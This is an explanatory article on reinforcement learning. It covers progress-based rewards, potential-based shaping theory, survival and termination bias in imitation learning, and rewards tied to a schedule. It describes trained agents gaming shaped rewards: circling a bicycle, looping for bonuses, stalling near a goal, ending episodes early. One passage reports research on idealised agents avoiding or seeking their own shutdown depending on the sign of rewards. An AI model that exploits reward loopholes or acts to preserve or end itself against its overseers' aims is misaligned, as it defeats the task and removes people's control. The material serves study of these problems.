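# Progress-based rewards and goal persistence in trained reinforcement learning agents

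## Goals, rewards and signals of progress

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical scores for the results, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that bring higher scores. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, programs to play board games, and language models to write software.

A score that comes only at the end of a long task provides little information for training. It does not distinguish actions that moved the task forward from those that changed nothing or undid earlier work, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Designers therefore often also reward the agent along the way for getting closer to the goal.

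It is less obvious whether a signal that things are going well makes an agent more or less likely to persist with its goal. If progress is rewarded, the agent has a reason to make more of it. But an agent that is ahead of schedule also has slack, which it could use to pursue something else.

### A robot in a corridor

For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel to a door at the far end of a ten-metre corridor. At each time step, it can take one of four actions: roll one metre forward, roll one metre back, stand still, or put the parcel down and quit. The state is the information it has for choosing an action: its position, whether it still holds the parcel, and what its camera shows.

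A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights.

After every action, the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 1 on the step that brings the parcel to the door and 0 on every other step. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) describes this kind of sparse reward, positive only at the goal state, as the usual way to represent a goal in the formalism. An episode is one attempt, and it ends when the robot delivers the parcel or quits. Either one puts the robot in a terminal state, after which it can receive no more reward.

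The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 at the start, and a delivery on the twentieth is worth only 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14. With γ = 1, both are worth 1, so the robot loses no reward by taking longer.

The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows its policy. For a robot that always rolls forward, V is about 0.59 at the four-metre mark and 0.66 at the five-metre mark.

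### Paying for progress

A potential, written Φ, assigns each state a number for how far the task has advanced. In the corridor Φ can simply be the distance covered divided by ten, so it runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the door. A progress reward is a reward during the task for getting closer to the goal, distinct from the reward for completing it. The simplest one pays the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state after the action: 0.1 for each metre forward, −0.1 for each metre back. (Potential-based shaping is the variant that adds the discounted change, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the task's own reward; *Event2Reward* (2026) does this with a learned estimate of a robot's progress as Φ.)

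Rewarding the change in Φ rather than its level matters a great deal. If the designer rewarded the level at every step, a robot that parked at the five-metre mark would receive 0.5 per step, and after three steps its total would exceed the reward for the delivery. *ViStep-RL* (2026) draws the same contrast for agents that work through a list of subgoals, each verified by a checker. When the reward is for change, a verified subgoal is rewarded once, and losing and regaining it nets zero progress, whereas a reward for the level is given again at every later step until the episode ends.

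Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* mentions robots that learned to walk from a reward proportional to forward motion, which is a progress reward. The same chapter warns against rewarding subgoals in chess, because a program rewarded for captures might find ways to take pieces while losing the game.

### Closer, faster, better than predicted

"Going well" can mean, among other things, that the robot is closer to the door than it was a step ago, which is a positive change in Φ.

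The robot may also be moving faster than required. If the parcel is due within twenty steps, the reference rate v*, the rate needed to stay on schedule, is 0.5 metres per step. The lead is the progress made so far minus the progress the schedule required by now. A robot that has covered six metres in eight steps, when the schedule required four, has a lead of two metres.

Or things may have turned out better than the agent's own value estimate predicted. The temporal-difference error measures this:

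δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward on that step, and δ is positive when the reward plus the discounted value of the new state exceeds the value of the old state.

The table takes four moments from different runs, with the delivery as the only reward and γ = 0.9.

| What happens | Change in Φ | Lead afterwards | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 of a normal run: the robot rolls from 4 m to 5 m | +0.1 | +2.5 m | 0 |
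| Step 6 of a normal run: a passer-by blocks the way for one step at 5 m | 0 | +2 m | −0.07 |
| Step 13 after a late start: the robot rolls from 4 m to 5 m | +0.1 | −1.5 m | 0 |
| Step 11 of a bad run: the robot stands at 2 m and sees that a fire door is open after all | 0 | −3.5 m | +0.23 |

In the first row, everything is going well, but the error is zero because the robot always rolls at this speed and its value estimate already accounts for that. An agent with accurate value estimates can be ahead of schedule on every run and still have an average error of zero. In the last row, the robot has not moved and is badly late, but the error is positive because its earlier estimate of 0.2 assumed a closed door and the new information is better than that.

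In the third row, the robot moves at twice the reference rate but is still behind, so "faster than required" is ambiguous. The robot would receive a positive reward if the designer rewarded its current pace, but a penalty if the designer rewarded its lead.

Required and predicted progress are easy to confuse, partly because the psychological literature allows actual progress to be compared with either. In Carver and Scheier's control theory, affect (the positive or negative side of feeling) reflects the rate of progress relative to a criterion, which can be either expected or intended progress, according to *Goal pursuit* (2024). A robot that normally covers one metre per step but averages 0.8 today is progressing more slowly than expected, even if the intended rate is lower than 0.8.

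### Where the signal acts

Suppose the designer has picked one of these signals. It can still affect the agent in three different places.

During training, the algorithm uses the reward to change the agent's weights so that actions that led to high returns become more probable. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as part of the environment, even when it runs on hardware inside a robot, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

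An engineer can also make the lead an input during work by adding it to the robot's sensor readings. The lead then becomes part of the state, and the policy can respond to it. Sutton and Barto allow a state to include memories, or even the fact of having just been surprised, so a temporal-difference error could serve as an input too. Without such an input, the robot described above cannot respond to its lead, because it has no clock and five metres after five steps is the same state to it as five metres after fifteen. One progress model can serve both in training and during work. Zhang and colleagues list training, monitoring, action selection and failure recovery among its uses.

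**As a quantity inside the network.** A trained network may compute something like a lead or a value estimate that no designer supplied, and its actions may depend on the result. Moerland and colleagues note that emotion-like signals tied to an agent's value function may well persist after learning has converged. Such a quantity would not appear in the reward log or the list of inputs, so a researcher has to look for it in the network's internal activity.

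These differences matter most for a frozen agent, a trained agent whose weights no longer change while people use it. Its policy takes only the state as input, so past rewards affect its behavior only through the policy they produced. If two training runs, one with progress rewards and one without, end in the same policy, the two agents will behave alike, whether or not rewards are still being calculated.

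A frozen agent can still respond to signs of progress. A coding agent that reads "seven of ten tests pass" in its working transcript may well act differently afterwards. But the result affects the agent only as an input, and whether the agent then presses on or eases off depends on how training shaped its response to such inputs.

### What the agent may do, and how to tell

The robot might also have a reason to leave the corridor halfway down, such as letters to sort in a side room. The psychological study *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* lists the options at such a point as increasing effort, coasting, abandoning the current goal or switching to another. For trained agents, the list also needs to include stalling and over-persistence.

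| Behaviour | In the corridor | What an observer must record |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: continuing to act toward a goal when stopping or switching is possible | The robot passes the side room and rolls on | That it could have left |
| Coasting: reducing effort after faster progress than required, without giving the goal up | Two metres ahead, it drops to half speed | Effort, and the lead when effort fell |
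| Switching: turning to another goal, with or without a later return | It parks the parcel and sorts letters | Work on both goals |
| Abandonment: stopping work on an unfinished goal for good | It puts the parcel down and never comes back | Everything up to the end of the episode |
| Stalling: staying on a task without finishing it, because the unfinished task keeps paying | It waits at 5 m, where each step pays 0.5 | The reward rule in training, and whether a robot trained without that payment finishes |
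| Over-persistence: continuing toward a goal when stopping or switching would be better | It pushes against a locked door until the battery dies | A standard for what was better |

Slowing down is not enough to establish coasting, since a robot also slows down on a wet floor. Coasting is easier to identify when there are two goals. In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver infer coasting when later performance is lower on the goal that was ahead, and they infer a shift of resources when performance is higher on the other goal.

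Leaving a goal can look like abandoning it until the agent returns, so it matters whether the task's rules preserve progress. In an experiment by Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, people filled a net with one kind of seafood over many trials, and switching to another kind emptied the net. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, let people collect sets of seven tokens and keep unfinished sets when they switched to another, so they could return later without losing progress. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) treats giving up a goal as a much bigger step than changing the plan for it. A robot that takes another corridor to the same door is still pursuing the same goal.

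Evaluators need to record how a run ends as well as whether the agent reached its goal. An agent told to switch on a lamp may do so and then wander until its steps run out, and an ordinary success score can treat this the same as never finding the lamp. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks separately whether the world meets the goal and whether the agent ended the episode with a true report. Evaluators also need to know whether the agent kept going on its own. In one condition of *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the harness (the software that runs the agent) sends an agent that stops early back to work up to six times, so some of the persistence in those runs comes from the harness.

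Over-persistence is the hardest to establish, because judging it requires a standard from outside the agent's behaviour. Suppose that in the token game each draw succeeds 20% of the time for one set and 80% of the time for another. A player with six of the seven tokens in the first set needs five more draws on average to finish it, while starting the second set from nothing takes 8.75, so staying is quicker. With only five tokens, the player needs ten more draws to finish the first set, so switching is quicker. A player who stays in both cases is equally persistent in each, but over-persistent only in the second, at least if the aim is to finish a set as soon as possible.

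Holton and colleagues compare people's choices with those of a model that simulates possible future offers and picks the option that fills a net fastest on average. They find the point at which a person is equally likely to stay or leave. If leaving is already clearly better at that point, according to the model, the person is biased toward staying. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) applies this measure to language models, though the point can't be computed for an agent that hardly ever leaves.

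Nobody has a model of the best choice for working agents, so in *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judge when an agent should stop by the evidence it has seen. They plant a fault in a coding task, such as a source folder the agent has no permission to edit, and mark the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that only outside help can fix it. Fruitless commands after that step count as over-persistence, and stopping before it counts as a premature handoff. Both kinds of run fail the task, so the final score doesn't distinguish them. The number of steps doesn't either, unless it is compared with the marked step.

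## Theory: which progress rewards leave the goal unchanged

Designers who add progress rewards usually want the agent to end up with the behaviour that the task's own reward would eventually produce alone. Whether it does depends on the exact form of the progress reward, as researchers learned partly from experiments with a simulated bicycle.

### The bicycle and the corridor

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first attempts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned reward on the half of each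 circle that headed toward the goal and lost none on the other half. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap with a 20-metre radius earned reward for about 40 metres of progress, even though the bicycle ended where it started.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, reproduces the problem. The robot starts in cell 0 with its parcel, the door is in cell 4, and the reward for a delivery is 10. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the designer adds 1 for each step toward the door and nothing for each step away. The straight route takes four steps, for a total reward of 4 + 10 = 14. A route with one step back needs five steps forward, so its total is 15. Each further step back adds another 1, so without a time limit no policy is best. If the episode ends after 100 steps, the best policy is to move back and forth and deliver the parcel on the last step, for a total of 62.

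A discount factor below 1 reduces the value of delayed rewards, so the same bonus may do no harm. In cell 3, delivering at once gives a return of 1 + 10 = 11. Stepping back first gives γ + 11γ², because the robot receives the bonus for re-entering cell 3 one step later and the 11 two steps later. This return is 9.81 at γ = 0.9 and 11.77 at γ = 0.99. Stepping back gives the higher return when γ is above about 0.956, and its advantage grows as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

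*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) recreates the bicycle problem on a 20 by 20 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The experiment used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and added 1 to the reward for every move right or down, the directions that lead to the goal. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at the task because it found a loop that let it keep collecting the bonus. At this discount, endlessly alternating one rewarded move with one unrewarded move is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50. A similar bonus did less damage in a second task, balancing a pole on a cart for as long as possible, because an agent that keeps going forever does well at that task.

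In the corridor, the designer can remove the extra reward for stepping back and forth by subtracting 1 for each step away from the door. Every step back then cancels one step forward, so every route to the door gives a total reward of 4 + 10.

| Route to the door (γ = 1) | Delivery reward only | +1 toward, 0 away | +1 toward, −1 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| One step back on the way | 10 | 15 | 14 |
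| Ten steps back on the way | 10 | 24 | 14 |

The last column doesn't make the robot hurry. All three routes were equally good under the delivery reward, and they are equally good now.

### The theorem

The rule in the last column pays the change in a potential, with Φ equal to the cell number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping, of which this rule is the case with γ = 1, is safe for any function Φ of the state. The shaping reward on a step from s to s′ is

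F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. By the theorem, adding F does not change which policies are optimal.

The designer doesn't need to know how the agent's actions change the state, and Φ doesn't need to be a good measure of progress. But γ in the formula must be the agent's discount factor. Klassen's slides, which assume a finite number of states, also list two conditions for γ = 1. The task must have a final state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state with probability 1. The five-cell corridor strictly needs a time limit, because a robot that could shuttle back and forth forever would violate the second condition.

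The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Suppose an episode runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃. The shaping rewards, each discounted to the start, are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode of N steps:

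return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it is already in s₀ when it first chooses an action. The other term, γᴺΦ(s_N), shrinks to zero if the episode never ends and γ is below 1, and it is zero in an episode that ends in a state with zero potential. In both cases shaping only subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return, whatever the agent does.

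The same argument works from any later state. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action doesn't change.

Leaving the discount out of the formula can reward the robot for stepping back and forth. Suppose γ = 0.9, but the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A step forward gives a reward of 1, and the step back gives a penalty of 1, discounted to 0.9 because it comes one step later. The robot returns to where it started with a net reward of 0.1. With the correct formula, the step from cell 0 to cell 1 gives a reward of 0.9, the step back gives a penalty of 1 × 0.9 after discounting, and the sum is zero.

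The plain difference can also keep a robot at a goal it should leave. Suppose the door is permanently locked and the robot could instead sort letters in cell 0 for a reward of 2. With the plain difference, walking to cell 3 and waiting there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the robot earns more by waiting at the locked door. With the correct formula, the walk earns 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 = 2.187, but each step of waiting in cell 3 then gives 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. Over an endless wait, these penalties add up to exactly −2.187 after discounting. Walking to the door and waiting there therefore earns 0 in total, as in the original task, and the robot should sort the letters.

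Any potential is allowed, so the designer could use V*(s), the value of the state under the best policy. The total reward on a step is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the temporal-difference error. Rewarding an agent for doing better than a fixed value function predicted is therefore potential-based shaping, and it doesn't change the optimal policy. As Klassen points out, using V* would make learning easy, because the optimal value of every state becomes zero. The best action has an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can tell them apart without waiting for the end of the episode. A designer who knew V* would have little need to train the agent, but an approximation can still help.

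### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a reward can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, there is some task in which adding it changes the optimal policy. A designer can't rule this out without assuming more about the task.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in some tasks. In the corridor, adding 1 for steps forward and nothing for steps back isn't potential-based, but the straight route stays optimal when γ = 0.9. It stops being optimal if γ rises to 0.99. Harutyunyan and colleagues say in a footnote that the potential-based form is necessary if the designer knows nothing about the task's dynamics. Grześ likewise points out that a designer who knows the transition probabilities could tune some other reward to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the tuning would be specific to those probabilities.

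The potential in potential shaping is like height on a hill. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended, whatever the route. The bicycle reward lacked this balance because it counted progress toward the goal but did not subtract movement away from it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes the analogy precise by showing that potential shaping is a gradient on the graph of states, and uses this to strengthen the 1999 results on when potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that is sure to leave the goal unchanged.

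### Shaping as a first guess

Shaping can affect learning even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora (2011) explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003.

He compares two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of Q for each action in each state. After each step, the algorithm computes an error, which is the reward plus γ times the highest entry for the new state, minus the entry for the action just taken. It then moves that entry by a fraction of the error. The first agent receives shaping rewards, while the second instead starts with Φ(s) added to all of its entries for each state s.

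Suppose both agents take their first step from cell 0 to cell 1, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to the cell number. The first agent starts with a table of zeros and receives a shaping reward of 1, so its error is 1. The second agent receives no reward, but its best entry for cell 1 is 1 and its entry for cell 0 is 0, so its error is also 1. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors stay equal as long as the two agents have the same experiences.

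The two agents' value tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Almost all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between a state's entries, so under these rules the two agents behave alike. Shaping therefore amounts to a first guess at the values, which experience gradually corrects.

A poor potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can still keep the agent from finding it in any reasonable time. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting entries are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic entries and deterministic moves, that time grows only polynomially.

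The proof covers agents that keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair, and it extends to several related algorithms. It doesn't cover neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful when states are continuous, but leaves the analysis to future work.

### What is left when an episode ends

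The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which final state the agent prefers. Grześ gives an example with two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0, and its potential is 1000. Entering the second gives a reward of 100, and its potential is 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the first, despite its reward of 0, whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

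The same mistake can also make it optimal for the robot to give up. Suppose the last step in the corridor, from cell 3 to the door, goes over a steep ramp. The robot gets across one time in five. Otherwise it slides back to cell 0 and the episode ends. Instead of trying the ramp, it can put the parcel down in cell 3 and quit. Under the task's own reward, trying the ramp has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and quitting has a value of 0, so the robot should try.

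Now the designer adds the change in Φ to the reward, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to the cell number even in final states. Quitting in cell 3 leaves Φ unchanged, so it gives a reward of 0. Trying the ramp gives 11 if the robot gets across and −3 if it slides back, which averages −0.2. The robot should now quit and keep the reward of 3 it has already received.

Grześ's remedy sets Φ to zero in whatever state the episode ends. Quitting in cell 3 then gives a return of −3. The ramp returns either 10 − 3 = 7 or 0 − 3 = −3, with an average of −1, so it is better than quitting by 2, as in the original task.

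The remedy also applies to time limits. If a time limit ends an episode in cell 2, cell 2 is a final state for that episode and needs a potential of zero, though it keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The final reward of −Φ cancels the shaping reward that the robot accumulated on the way.

With γ = 1, the potential at the endings can be any constant, not just zero, as long as it is the same for all of them. Every route in the table above ended at the door, so a potential of 4 there did no harm. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 4 at the door has the same effect as raising the delivery reward from 10 to 13.6. This could make the robot stay with the parcel when another goal is worth more.

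### Two partial repairs

Engineers have often blocked the loops without meeting the conditions of the theorem. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to find their way around London, Paris and New York using images from Google Street View. An agent reached its goal when it came within 100 metres. From 200 metres inward, it could also receive an early reward:

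early reward = max(0, min(1, (200 − d)/100)) × goal reward

where d is the distance to the goal in metres. At 150 metres this is half the goal reward. The formula rewards the level of progress rather than the change, so an agent could have collected reward by moving around near the goal. To prevent this, the researchers paid the early reward only once at each location and only while the distance was falling.

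This removes the loops, but the total reward still depends on the route. The images are 10 metres apart on average. If they were exactly 10 metres apart, an agent heading straight for the goal would collect 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5 times the goal reward along the way, before discounting. An agent on a winding route that passes more locations, each closer than the last, would collect more. The researchers kept the zone small and relied mainly on a curriculum that began with nearby goals, partly because large zones of early reward carried a greater risk of degenerate strategies.

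*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) came closer to Grześ's remedy. Its agents follow instructions in a grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a green key. An agent gets a bonus λ for completing a simpler instruction that seems to help, such as going to the red ball, and can earn each bonus only once per episode. If it then completes the whole task, the algorithm subtracts all the bonuses from the final reward, scaling them up to offset discounting. With γ = 0.9, for example, it subtracts 0.1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.29 for a bonus of 0.1 earned ten steps before the end. Every successful episode therefore has the same return as it would without bonuses.

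Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues considered taking these back too, which would have satisfied the theory. But every failed episode would then have had a return of zero, and the agents might have learned more slowly. They instead keep λ small enough that no failed episode can have a higher return than an optimal successful one:

λ < γᴴr_H / n

Here H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last step, and n is the number of simpler instructions. In one of their tasks, H is 128, n is 36 and r_H is 2, while the reward for a quick success is nearly 20. With γ = 0.99, λ must stay below about 0.015. They allow larger bonuses when the designer knows more about the task, such as how many steps a good policy needs.

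The limit compares the rewards of individual episodes, so it doesn't account for the chance that an attempt fails. Suppose success earns a reward of 10 and an agent can safely collect bonuses worth 3 without succeeding. The bonuses are well below the reward for success. But if the agent has to give them up for a one-in-five chance of success, the attempt has an expected reward of only 2, so the agent does better by not trying.

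### Wrong estimates and unfinished training

An inaccurate measure of progress doesn't by itself invalidate the theorem, because Φ can be any function of the state. If a learned progress model rates cell 1 as nearly at the door, training may take longer, but the optimal policy stays the same.

Inconsistent ratings are worse, because the terms cancel only if each state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves. If the model rates cell 2 at 2.5 as the robot arrives and at 2 as it leaves, the robot gains 0.5 on every visit and can again earn reward by moving in loops. If the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero, the agent also earns reward for ending an episode in a state that the model overrates, such as a program that looks finished but doesn't work.

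Even with a correct potential, the theorem is about optimal policies, and a real training run usually stops before it finds one. Part of the guarantee also applies to suboptimal policies, because shaping lowers every policy's expected return from state s by the same amount, Φ(s). A policy whose expected return is 1 below the optimum with shaping is therefore also 1 below it without shaping.

But policies that fall equally short can behave very differently. Suppose two robots in the original corridor, with no ramp, each deliver nine parcels out of ten. On the tenth run, one puts the parcel down in cell 3, while the other pushes against a side wall until time runs out. With γ = 1, both have an average return of 9, but the first robot abandons a goal it should keep and the second persists with an action that can't work. The policy a training run produces depends on the starting values, what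 the agent happened to try and when the engineers stopped training. Shaping affects the first two.

Shaping can help only if the learning algorithm gives separate credit to separate steps. Some algorithms instead credit every action in an episode with the return of the whole episode. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the return of every episode from a given start state by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), so these algorithms can't use it to identify which actions made progress.

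With the final potential set to zero and γ = 1, an optimal agent's return is exactly 10 higher if it goes on to the door than if it quits, whether it is in cell 0 or cell 3 and however much shaping reward it has already received. Early progress therefore gives it no reason to give up, and no extra reason to stay if a better goal comes along. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an agent produced by a finite training run. Two frozen agents trained with the same potential, one for a day and one for a month, may respond quite differently to being ahead of schedule, and only testing them can show how.

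## Theory: when an agent gains by stopping, and what a schedule adds

Potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, gives an agent no new reason to finish, stall or quit, but many other changes to the reward do. The simplest is to add or subtract 1 on every step. If every episode lasts 100 steps, this makes no difference, because every policy gains or loses the same 100. But if the agent's actions decide when the episode ends, adding 1 favours long episodes and subtracting 1 favours short ones.

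A reward for being ahead of schedule contains such a constant. Its effects are easiest to see in imitation learning, where researchers introduced it by accident.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert without a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert's demonstrations and not from the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to act as the demonstrations do.

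This reward is commonly computed as −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or as log D, which is always negative. Both formulas give the highest reward for the most expert-like action, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that they can produce very different behaviour. Many algorithms give the terminal state a reward of zero, often only implicitly. An agent with positive rewards therefore loses by ending the episode, and an agent with negative rewards gains by ending it, whether or not it has done the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

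Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A second policy returns from the middle to the start once, then follows the expert's path to the goal. The move from start to middle is half of the moves under either policy, so a fully trained discriminator gives it D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.30 (with logarithms to base 10). The move to the goal is half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the second policy's, which gives D = 2/3 and a reward of 0.48. The expert never moves back to the start, so the reward for that move is about zero.

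With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06, so the agent can get a higher return from the discriminator's rewards than the expert does by putting off the goal. With these rewards, the expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73. Jena and colleagues get a similar threshold for an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other. An agent that copies the expert until just before the goal, then alternates between expert and non-expert actions forever, gets at least the expert's return if γ is about 0.618 or higher. Most training runs use a γ close to 1, which is above both thresholds.

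Survival bias can also look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the reward was the same positive number on every step. Without demonstrations to copy, the robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task itself rewards staying upright. The same reward formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

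Termination bias can depend on the stage of training. A third reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training most rewards are negative because the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end episodes early to avoid further penalties, instead of imitating the expert.

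Their remedy is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the terminal state as well. If the expert's episodes end there, ending an episode becomes expert-like behaviour. Jena and colleagues object that this doesn't separate good endings from bad ones. In one of their grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In another, stepping into lava ends the episode just as reaching the goal does. In both worlds, agents trained with either the always-negative reward or Jena and colleagues' version of the remedy settled on poor policies, though each result is an average of only three runs.

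Jena and colleagues prefer the third formula, because an agent that loops then receives penalties that cancel its gains. That formula also fails on some tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared the formulas on six standard control tasks. The always-positive reward came close to or exceeded the expert's score on all six. On a scale where the expert scores 1, the third formula scored roughly zero on three tasks and 0.32 on a fourth, and the always-negative formula scored roughly zero on all four. All three formulas worked on the other two tasks, a running cheetah and a reaching arm. Both run for a fixed number of steps, so the agent can't end them early and the sign of the reward matters much less.

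### A test with three states

A high score on a variable-length task may therefore reflect the sign of the reward more than what the agent learned from the expert. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced two tests to separate these effects, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Each has three states. The agent can alternate between the first two for up to ten steps or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay as long as it can, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as it can.

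They ran each algorithm 15 times with different random seeds. The algorithms included three implementations of GAIL, the best-known form of adversarial imitation learning. Two of these matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the opposite. All three had demonstrations from an optimal expert in both tests, so none had learned when to stop. Anyone who had run only one of the tests would have concluded that some had.

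Another algorithm in the comparison learns a reward from judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better. The implementation compared stretches of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tests, so the judgements contained no information. The agent kept whatever reward its network happened to start with, and behaved perfectly in some runs and randomly in others.

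Designers can also use the bias on purpose. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) made all rewards negative in a simulated aircraft-landing task because the end of an episode there generally means success. They used positive rewards in their two fixed-length tasks and noted that this choice was arbitrary.

### What the agent receives after the end

These failures come from software details, but the same thing happens to an ideal agent. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They define death as the point after which the environment delivers no more observations or rewards. They prove that, for this agent, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of zero forever.

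It follows that if rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it, provided some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Changing the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse its behaviour.

This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change which policy is best, but that result assumes that every policy collects the constant for the same number of steps. With γ = 0.9, adding c to each reward adds 10c to the return of a run that never ends, but only about 4.1c to a run that ends after five steps. The difference would vanish if the agent also received c, instead of zero, at every step after the run ends.

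Martin and colleagues suggest that the range of rewards could be used to control an agent's tendency to preserve itself. They tentatively propose that negative rewards might lead an agent to shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so, though they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. They study idealized mathematical agents that no computer could run, and warn that real ones may behave differently. But *DERAIL* shows the same reversal in small trained agents.

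### Rewarding speed relative to a schedule

The derivations and worked examples from here on are original, except where a source is named. Suppose the designer wants to reward an agent for moving faster than the reference rate v*, and on every step adds

k(ΔΦ − v*)

Here ΔΦ is the progress made on that step and k sets the size of the reward. With γ = 1, the total over T steps is

k(Φ_T − Φ_0) − k·v*·T

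The first part is a progress reward, in which the intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. The second part is a constant penalty of k·v* per step, so the schedule adds a termination bias whose size the designer can calculate in advance.

Whether the agent should continue depends on how fast it can go from now on. Suppose that D units of progress remain and that the agent moves at a steady speed v. It needs D/v more steps, so finishing adds kD − k·v*·D/v to its total, while quitting adds nothing. If completing the task also gives a reward R, the agent should continue when

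R + kD(1 − v*/v) > 0

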